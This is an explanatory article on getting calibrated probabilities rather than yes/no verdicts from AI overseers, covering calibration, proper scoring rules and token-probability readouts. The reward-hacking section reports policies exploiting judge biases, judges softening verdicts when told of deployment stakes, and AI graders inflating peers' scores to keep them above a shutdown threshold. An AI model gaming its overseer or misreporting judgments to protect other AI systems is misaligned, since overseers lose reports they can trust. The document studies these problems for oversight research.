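# Eliciting calibrated probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts from AI overseers

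## What an AI overseer reports: yes/no verdicts and probabilities

An AI overseer is a model that judges the work of another model. It may grade an exam answer, look for a flaw in a proof, or decide whether a coding agent's next command is safe. Many overseers answer yes or no, which is called a binary verdict. An overseer can also state a probability, called its credence, such as 0.8 that the proof is correct. The choice between a verdict and a credence determines how much a user learns from each judgment. When the judgments are used to train another model, it also affects what that model learns to do.

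### Why models judge other models

People are slow and get tired, and there is far too much for them to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped looking closely at what they approved. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that users were careless. Still, in Anthropic's own tests, auto mode, which has a model handle the approvals, did at least as well as manual review on every measure.

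AI work can also be difficult to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A specialist may need weeks to referee one such paper. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Model judges are already widely used, but the more elaborate protocols for scalable oversight mostly remain research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using them in production.

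An overseer can fill several roles. A grader, or judge, scores a finished output, sometimes for a benchmark or leaderboard. A monitor watches a system at work and blocks or flags particular actions, as auto mode does. In debate, two strong models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and each debater oversees the other because it gains by exposing the other's mistakes. *LLM Wardens* (2026) lists debate among the proposals for evaluators who know less than the AI. An overseer can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

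When an overseer supplies the reward for training, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several answers. The overseer scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from the model it started as. With a yes/no overseer, the reward can be simple. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge reads an answer and one criterion, then writes "True" or "False", and the answer receives a fixed number of points only if the verdict is "True".

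Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, scores each answer only relative to its group, the set of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*). Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer gets the same verdict, all the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

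### What a yes/no verdict discards

Suppose an overseer gives one output a 0.51 chance of being correct and another a 0.99 chance. With a threshold of 0.5, both become "yes". If the probabilities are calibrated, about 49 of every 100 outputs rated 0.51 are incorrect, compared with about 1 of every 100 rated 0.99. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability that the judging model has already computed.

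The lost information can matter a great deal in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or to reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At the default threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models it trained learned to answer everything. So Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which meant requiring a credence above 0.98. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a credence of 0.96. It also rejected ten of the other eleven correct training answers about capitals of former states. On questions outside the training set, the trained model refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had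 known before training.

If the reward had been the credence itself, "Rome" would have received 0.96, more than the 0.5 for "I don't know". But a credence preserves the overseer's mistakes along with the rest of its information, so every wrong answer that the judge scored above 0.5 would also have beaten "I don't know". Those lenient judgments were the reason for raising the bar.

### Calibration and discrimination

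Credences can be good in two ways. The table shows ten invented judgments, with a verdict of "yes" for any credence above 0.5.

| Output | Credence that it is good | Verdict | Actually good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.90 | yes | no |
| D | 0.65 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.51 | yes | no |
| F | 0.45 | no | no |
| G | 0.35 | no | yes |
| H | 0.30 | no | no |
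| I | 0.25 | no | no |
| J | 0.15 | no | no |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the outputs that get 0.8, about 80% should turn out good. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sorts predictions into bins of equal width and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. For yes/no outcomes, *Classifier Calibration* (2021) averages the gaps across bins and weights each bin by the number of judgments in it:

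$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average credence in } b - \text{share of good outputs in } b\,\bigr|$$

Take two bins here, above and below 0.5. Outputs A to E have an average credence of 0.80, but only three of the five are good, a gap of 0.20. Outputs F to J average 0.30 and one in five is good, a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half the judgments, so the ECE is 0.15. (With ten judgments this is mostly noise. A serious estimate needs hundreds.)

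Real judges show gaps of this size. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test in which a judge gave the probability that answer A was better than answer B for 490 pairs. When the judge gave a probability of 0.8 or more, the average was 0.88 and A won 76% of the time, so the judge was overconfident but still usable. When it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the average was 0.69 but A won only 46% of the time, so picking B would have been slightly better.

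Discrimination is the ability to rank good outputs above bad ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table has four good and six bad outputs, which makes 24 pairs. The good output has the higher credence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Using only the verdicts turns ten of the pairs into ties and lowers the AUROC to 0.71.

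Neither property guarantees the other. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that ranks patients correctly by risk but overstates everyone's risk. Similarly, halving every credence in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but none would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

An overseer can also fail in the opposite way, by being perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Four of the ten outputs are good, so an overseer that reports 0.4 every time has an ECE of exactly zero, better than the 0.15 of the overseer in the table. But its AUROC is 0.5, since every pair is a tie, and its reports don't help the user tell good outputs from bad ones. Forecasters have known about this problem for decades. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated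 classifiers* (2013) contrasts a forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain with one who says only 0 or 1 and is always right; both can count as calibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who is almost always right, and so serves any decision-maker better than the calibrated one who always says 50%.

This makes ECE a poor target for training. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on every calibration measure known before the one it introduces, always predicting the base rate gives an error at least as low as honest, informative prediction does. Proper scoring rules, which score each stated probability against the outcome, avoid this problem.

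Whether a user needs calibrated credences or only a correct ranking depends on the decision. If there is time to recheck only one of the five outputs that passed, the user can pick E, which has the lowest credence, 0.51, and is bad. Picking at random among five identical yeses would find a bad output only two times in five. Only the ranking matters here, and Gulati and Wunder make the general point that, for a fixed number of reviews, any rescaling that keeps the order selects the same cases. A rule such as "release anything above 0.95" works as intended only if 0.95 means 95%. Rechecking doubtful cases would still miss output C, which is bad but has a credence of 0.90, so a credence helps no more than a verdict with this kind of confident error.

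### Credences and other graded scores

A graded score is any judgment that can take more than two values. A credence is one kind, and others measure severity, overall quality, or the share of claims in a text that are correct. These scores are easy to confuse because all of them can appear as a number between 0 and 1.

If a biography makes ten factual claims and nine are correct, the share of correct claims is 0.9. An overseer that has spotted the false claim should put its credence that the biography is free of errors near 0. If the error is a birth date off by a day, its severity is low, and the overseer might rate the biography's quality 8 out of 10. These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. Only the credence can be calibrated in the sense above, because it is the probability of something that is either true or false, whereas a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't correspond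 to any event that should happen 80% of the time.

Experiments often change the number of values a reward can take and the question it answers at the same time. Chen and colleagues compared a yes/no reward with two graded ones, a 0–10 rating of overall quality and the percentage of correct claims. The yes/no reward was 1 only if a checking model found no contradiction between the whole response and a set of retrieved documents. Moving from the percentage to the yes/no reward therefore changes both the number of possible values and the question. Neither graded reward was a probability that the response is error-free.

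Some failures of graded rewards have little to do with probability. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward computed from the number of supported claims and the total number of claims. The reward's relevance term contributed little, so a policy could raise its score with true statements that didn't address the prompt. This is a good reason to distrust that reward, but much weaker evidence against an overseer that states how likely an answer is to be correct.

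### Two ways to game an overseer

In reward hacking, the policy raises its score by exploiting the overseer's errors instead of doing the task better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Hacking occurs when training pushes up the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. To study this, they planted biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight set-ups, the policy found the bonus, and its total score kept climbing while its score without the bonus levelled off or dropped. On a strict test of instruction following, one policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without it. Because the biases were planted, these results show how reward hacking can happen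 but not how common it is with ordinary judges.

In the other kind of gaming, the overseer misreports by giving a different judgment from the one it would give if its answer had no consequences. The policy may have done nothing wrong. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) showed judges the same responses with and without a sentence about consequences. When one judge read that high scores would lead to the evaluated model being deployed to millions of users, it marked 23.3% of borderline-harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. Its written reasoning never mentioned the sentence. This shows that verdicts shift with the stakes, but it is weak evidence of intent, especially since the prospect of a wide release should make a judge stricter. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports more worrying behavior, with models acting to protect another AI without being told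 to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes AI graders that inflated weak peers' scores to keep them above a shutdown threshold.

A model's verdict can also differ from the information inside it when the model has no motive to misreport. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier that used the same judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after cues such as length were removed. The classifier had no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time.

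The two kinds of gaming call for different defenses. Rewarding an overseer for honesty does not by itself stop reward hacking, because a policy can still exploit the overseer's honest mistakes. An overseer that makes very few mistakes is also no use if it deliberately skews its reports away from what it believes.

### The case for each format

Probabilities are useful mostly because people can decide how to act on them. A hospital and a brainstorming tool can run the same overseer with different thresholds. People can also handle uncertain cases differently. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes sending easy cases to cheap models and saving expensive judges or human reviewers for the uncertain ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the user choose a tolerable error rate, then uses human-labelled examples to set an uncertainty threshold that, with high confidence, keeps the judge's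 errors below that rate on the cases it decides. An unsure judge first searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it passes the case to a person. This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, which is less likely to hold for a policy in training because its outputs keep changing.

Yes/no answers have practical advantages. People can label an output acceptable or not much more easily than they can say whether 0.7 was the right credence for it. Agreement may also be easier. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), pairs of model judgments agreed 94.08% of the time on two-valued verdicts and 92.28% when a third value was available, though the difference is small and neither format used probabilities. Agreement also doesn't always fall as scales get finer. Among the scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), human and model ratings agreed most on 0–5 and least on 0–10, but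 that study didn't test credences.

The stronger argument, from Chen and colleagues, is that a yes/no reward resists hacking during training because it gives no partial credit for stylistic changes that could mislead a graded score. GRPO's arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose an overseer gives four answers to one prompt credences of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. After the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, they become about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, exactly what credences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 would produce. A difference of 0.01, perhaps caused by a more polished tone, can therefore affect the policy as much as a difference of 0.10 that reflects real quality. A yes/no overseer with its threshold at 0.5 passes all four answers, so the policy learns nothing from them. This protects the policy if the judge merely liked the tone, but it loses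 useful information if the 0.93 answer really is better.

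## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

Anyone who wants honest probabilities from an overseer has to decide how to score them, and some natural choices reward exaggeration. Suppose an overseer believes with probability $p$ that a claim is true, and reports the probability $r$. A scoring rule sets one loss, $\ell_1(r)$, for the case where the claim turns out true, and another, $\ell_0(r)$, for the case where it turns out false. The overseer's expected loss is

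$$L(r) = p\,\ell_1(r) + (1-p)\,\ell_0(r)$$

The rule is proper if, for every $p$, the honest report $r = p$ minimizes expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most obvious rule is absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. Its expected value is

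$$L(r) = p(1-r) + (1-p)r = p + (1-2p)\,r$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so its minimum is at $r = 0$ or $r = 1$ (unless $p$ is exactly 0.5, when every report has the same expected loss). If the overseer's belief is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. An overseer trained to minimize absolute error would therefore learn to give yes/no verdicts, reporting only 0 or 1.

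Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example, in which someone is about to draw a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A credence of 1/3 in each color has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A credence of 0 in all three colors has a total error of only 1, even though one of them is certain to be drawn.

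Squaring the error solves the problem. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is $(1-r)^2$ for a true claim and $r^2$ for a false one. Differentiating the expected loss gives

$$L'(r) = -2p(1-r) + 2(1-p)r = 2(r-p)$$

The slope is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at $r = p$. The logarithmic score is $-\ln r$ for a true claim and $-\ln(1-r)$ for a false one, and the same step gives

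$$L'(r) = -\frac{p}{r} + \frac{1-p}{1-r} = \frac{r-p}{r(1-r)}$$

The denominator is positive, so this slope also changes sign only at $p$. Both rules are therefore strictly proper. The table shows the expected losses for an overseer who believes the probability is 0.7.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
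| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The expected Brier loss also equals $p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$. The term $p(1-p)$, 0.21 in this case, is uncertainty that no report can remove, and $(r-p)^2$ is the loss added by misreporting.

Proper scores also reward an overseer for knowing more, which expected calibration error doesn't. On the ten invented judgments in the earlier table, the overseer's average Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 it would get by saying 0.4 every time.

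Scoring a verdict as right or wrong is also proper, but not strictly proper. If the overseer's belief is 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "yes" and have the same expected score. The overseer therefore has no reason to be more precise than saying truthfully which side of 0.5 its belief is on.

### The convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and they all have the same structure. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits this result to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version. The structure is easiest to see if we flip the signs so that higher scores are better.

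Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest overseer whose belief is $p$. A rule is proper exactly when $G$ is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, and the scores have the form

$$S(r,1) = G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r), \qquad S(r,0) = G(r) - r\,G'(r)$$

These expressions are the heights, at 1 and at 0, of the tangent line that touches $G$ at $r$. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this picture to explain the theorem. Choosing a report means choosing a tangent line, and the expected score is that line's height at the overseer's true belief $p$. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no tangent line is higher at $p$ than the one that touches the curve there, which is the line for the honest report $r = p$.

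For the Brier score, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$. The tangent to $G$ at $p = 0.7$ passes through −0.09 at $p = 1$ and −0.49 at $p = 0$, which are the two possible scores for a report of 0.7. The tangent at $p = 1$ is at −0.30 when $p = 0.7$, while the curve itself is at −0.21. An overseer that believes 0.7 but reports 1 therefore lowers its expected score by 0.09.

The theorem also works in reverse, so a designer can derive a strictly proper rule from any strictly convex curve. The rule penalizes small misreports heavily where the curve bends sharply and hardly at all where it is nearly straight. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, with a second derivative of 2. The logarithmic score's curve has a second derivative of $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99.

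The Brier and logarithmic rules therefore penalize confident errors very differently. If an overseer gives a false claim a credence of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, the Brier loss is 0.81, 0.98 or 0.998, so the last two are nearly the same. The logarithmic loss is 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9, and it grows without limit as the credence approaches 1.

The choice of scoring rule matters for an overseer that watches for rare disasters. Suppose a monitor assigns a 1% probability to a command destroying a database, but reports 0. Its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0001. Training on the Brier score would therefore do little to teach the monitor to distinguish risks of 1 in 100 from risks of 1 in 10,000, even though its users may care about little else. The logarithmic score penalises such errors much more heavily, but it is also more sensitive to bad labels, since one mislabelled example can outweigh hundreds of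 correctly labelled ones.

Capping the logarithmic loss to avoid infinities can make the rule improper. With a cap of 4.6, an overseer whose belief is 0.98 has an expected loss of 0.098 if it reports 0.98 and 0.092 if it reports 1. Restricting reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 avoids infinite losses without creating this incentive to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

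### A credence as many verdicts

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish described proper scores in terms of decisions. Levinstein explains the idea with Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 1 if she carries it in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if she goes without it in the rain, and nothing if she goes without it on a dry day. If her credence in rain is $x$, carrying it has an expected loss of $2 - x$ and leaving it has an expected loss of $4x$. She should carry it when $x$ is above 0.4, so credences of 0.41 and 0.99 are equally good for this decision.

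Every choice between two actions has a threshold like this, which Levinstein calls $q$. After removing the losses that Alice can't avoid and rescaling the rest, acting on a false claim costs $q$ and failing to act on a true one costs $1-q$. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions are coming can add up the losses over all thresholds, giving each a weight $m(q)$ that reflects how likely and how important it is:

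$$\ell_1(r) = \int_r^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq, \qquad \ell_0(r) = \int_0^r q\,m(q)\,dq$$

If the claim is true, the mistakes are at thresholds above $r$, where the credence was too low to justify acting. If it is false, they are at thresholds below $r$. Schervish proved that every such sum is a proper score and that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score is such a sum.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. For every belief $t$, reporting $t$ must minimize the expected loss, so the derivative of that loss with respect to the report is zero at $t$: $t\,\ell_1'(t) + (1-t)\,\ell_0'(t) = 0$. Therefore $\ell_1'(t) = -(1-t)\,m(t)$ and $\ell_0'(t) = t\,m(t)$ for some non-negative $m(t)$, and integrating these gives the formulas above.

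A constant weight of 2 produces the Brier score. For example, a credence of 0.7 in a false claim leads to a mistake at every threshold below 0.7, and the weighted penalties for these mistakes add up to $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The logarithmic score has the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, so thresholds near 0 and 1 count most. The spherical score, another common proper rule, gives more weight to thresholds near 0.5. In each case the weight is the second derivative of $G$, so the curve and the threshold weights describe the same scoring rule.

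If a scoring rule puts all its weight on one threshold, only the verdict at that threshold affects the score. A verdict shows only whether the overseer's credence is above or below the threshold. If everyone who uses an overseer will always apply the same threshold, a verdict at that threshold is all they need.

Levinstein suggests choosing a scoring rule according to the decisions one expects to face. A homeowner buying fire insurance cares whether the risk is 0.01 or 0.0001, while someone planning a picnic mostly cares whether rain is more likely than not. By the same reasoning, a scoring rule for a monitor of dangerous actions should put a lot of weight on low probabilities of harm.

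### Penalties for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way of grading models that tests one threshold at a time. The paper argues that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for abstaining.

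Under their scheme, each question comes with a stated confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only then. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. The preprint gives 2 for 0.75, a misprint that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. A penalty of 100 points, which *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) included in prompts to frontier models, corresponds to a threshold of about 0.99.

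The scheme works just as well for an overseer that can accept an output or pass it to a person. Yue and Vance use rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Doubling these and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, which are the rewards in Kalai and colleagues' scheme at a threshold of 0.5.

Multiplying every score by $1-t$ doesn't change the best choice at any threshold $t$. A correct answer then earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this version. Alice's umbrella problem has the same stakes, so the scheme is one component of a proper score. Suppose a model answers at every threshold below $r$ and abstains above it. Adding up its rescaled scores over all thresholds, with a weight of 2, gives $1-(1-r)^2$ if its answer is right and $-r^2$ if it is wrong. This total is the negative of the Brier score, plus 1 if the answer is right.

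Averaging the original scores without the rescaling gives a different rule. An overseer that reports credence $r$ scores $r$ if the claim is true and $r + \ln(1-r)$ if it is false. The score for a false claim is −0.50 at a credence of 0.7, −1.40 at 0.9, and falls without limit as the credence approaches 1. So a rule can reward an overseer with its own credence whenever a claim is true and still get honest reports, if the penalty for false claims has the right shape. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves more generally that any reward for true claims that never falls as the credence rises has a matching penalty for false ones.

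Kalai and colleagues point out that an evaluator can vary the threshold $t$ and check whether accuracy and error rates change as they should. They call this behavioral calibration. The model doesn't have to state a number, but the evaluator has to test several thresholds. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave eight models a threshold of 0.9 on engineering problems and notes that one threshold can't show whether abstention changes with $t$.

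### What people do when they see the incentives

These results assume that the reporter maximizes the expected score, which people often don't do. A risk-averse person may accept a slightly lower expected payment to avoid a bad outcome, which under a Brier-style payment means reporting a probability closer to 0.5. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) works out how the payments must change to make honesty optimal again. Economists also use the binarized scoring rule, in which the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

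Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn. The students saw the probability that it had picked the red one, such as 8 in 10, and then reported how likely red was. The correct answer was on the screen, so the experimenters could count any other number as a false report. A report of $r$ won $8 with probability $1-(1-r)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-r^2$ if it was blue. When the probability of red was 0.8, the chances of winning were:

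| Report | If red | If blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payoffs.

| What students learned about the payoffs | False reports | False reports when the probability wasn't 0.5 |
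|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A short description of the payment procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The exact chances of winning, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Explaining the incentives in full nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Another group started without the numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

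In the group with the exact chances, the average false report was off by about 0.17, and most false reports for probabilities other than 0.5 fell between the true value and 0.5. The payoffs may explain why. When the true probability is 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points in the unlikely case and lowers it by only 5 in the likely case, while the overall chance drops by just 1. Some students wrote that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Separate measures of risk aversion didn't predict who misreported. The calculator seemed to help, but the overall improvement of 9 points could have been due to chance.

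In a further test, Danz and colleagues showed 162 people the pairs of winning chances without asking for any beliefs. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance, so confusion about reporting a probability was probably not the main problem.

The same pattern appears with methods other than the binarized rule. For the ordinary quadratic rule, Danz and colleagues found that 39.2% of reports on probabilities other than 0.5 were false with full information, compared with 25.6% without it. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) reported that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under another standard method. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

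The main groups in the 2022 study all faced the same rule and differed only in what they were told about it, so these experiments don't show that paying for accuracy is worse than not paying. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which proper rules did better than improper ones or no incentives. But they question whether people have exact probabilities to report. They suggest, for reasons unrelated to reward hacking, that researchers could sometimes ask only a yes/no question about whether a belief is above the cutoff that matters.

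### What carries over to trained models

The students misreported more after studying the payoffs, but ordinary training doesn't require a model to study or understand the scoring rule. An algorithm that minimizes the average Brier or logarithmic loss moves the model toward reports that score better. The algorithm also has no risk aversion unless someone builds it in, for instance by transforming the scores. The derivations above therefore apply more directly to a model trained on a proper score than to a student choosing a lottery. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score in training by adding a Brier term to a reward for correct answers. A model that only reads about the rule in its prompt is more like the students, because its response depends on how it interprets the instructions.

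Proper scoring rules penalize small misreports only slightly. If the right credence is 0.7, reporting 0.6 raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.01, while on a single claim it raises the loss by 0.07 if the claim is true and lowers it by 0.13 if the claim is false. It takes about 340 such claims for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. The logarithmic score needs about 350, so switching rules doesn't help much in the middle of the scale. An overseer can still learn from many claims at once during training, but small biases will be slow to disappear.

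Another difference is that the experimenters gave the students the right probability, whereas a model has to work it out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that its own rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. For a trained overseer, an "honest" probability can only mean the best one it can compute from what it has learned. If a policy exploits the overseer's honest mistakes, a proper score can correct them only after someone checks those answers and uses the results to train the overseer. The guarantee also assumes that someone eventually observes the outcome and that the report doesn't influence it.

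## Reading a probability out of a language model, and how far to trust it

A scoring rule needs a probability, but most judges write text. A readout is a method of getting a probability from the judge. Different readouts can give very different probabilities, such as 0.99 and 0.6, for the same judge and the same output.

### The probability of the verdict token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Usually the software picks one token and throws the rest of this distribution away. If the prompt tells the judge to answer YES or NO, though, the probabilities at that position already express a degree of confidence. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell "yes", which gives a total $Y$, and do the same for "no", which gives $N$. The judge's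 credence is then

$$p = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Suppose "YES" has a probability of 0.60, "Yes" 0.10, "NO" 0.20 and "No" 0.05, while unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.05. The credence is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

Reading a probability from a model's token probabilities takes no computation beyond the judgment itself, but the user needs access to them, and the commercial interface that Gulati and Wunder examined shows only those of the 20 most likely tokens. Dividing by the total probability of the permitted answers rarely hides much probability on other answers. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, read two open-weight models this way on 37 datasets. The median share of probability on the permitted answers was 0.997 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-E4B.

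The number may not be calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that such probabilities were often well calibrated, but Deußer and colleagues note that later training, which teaches models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, tends to make calibration worse. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, collect older findings that the probabilities shift with the wording and order of the options. The most likely first token can also differ from the answer the model would go on to write.

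A judge that gives ratings assigns a probability to each possible rating. Suppose it rates answers from 1 to 9. For answer A it puts 0.6 on a rating of 7 and 0.4 on 8, and for answer B it puts 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 5. The answers tie if we compare their most likely ratings (the modes), which are both 7, but A wins if we compare the means, which are 7.4 and 6.2.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's rating distribution with its mode on pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four judge models, three question formats, prompts with and without reasoning, and five groups of test items. Much of the gain came from ties. When GPT-4o rated answers separately and without reasoning, the modes tied in 17% of pairs on one benchmark,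 and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs. Using the mean raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. When GPT-4o rated both answers in a single prompt, accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 87.6%. These results show that the part of the distribution the mode discards can contain information about quality, though a mean rating isn't a credence.

The judges in that study date from 2024. Today's judges usually reason before they answer, so the study's finding that reasoning narrows the distribution is more important now. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate ratings was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Once a judge has written an argument for "yes", the verdict token mostly completes that argument. Suppose six in ten of a judge's possible lines of reasoning end in a near-certain "yes" and the other four in a near-certain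 "no". The probability of "yes" at the verdict token will be about 0.99 or 0.01, depending on which line the judge happened to write, although 0.6 would better summarize its view.

Reasoning can still be worth using despite this drawback. The small models mostly needed it when they had to name the better answer directly. But in the two formats that used ratings, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

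### Written confidence, repeated samples and probes

The simplest method is to ask the judge to write a number, such as "85% confident", with its verdict. This works with any chat model and adds only a few tokens. Tian and colleagues argued in 2023 that written numbers can be better than token probabilities. However, the written number is itself generated text, and models tend to write high numbers.

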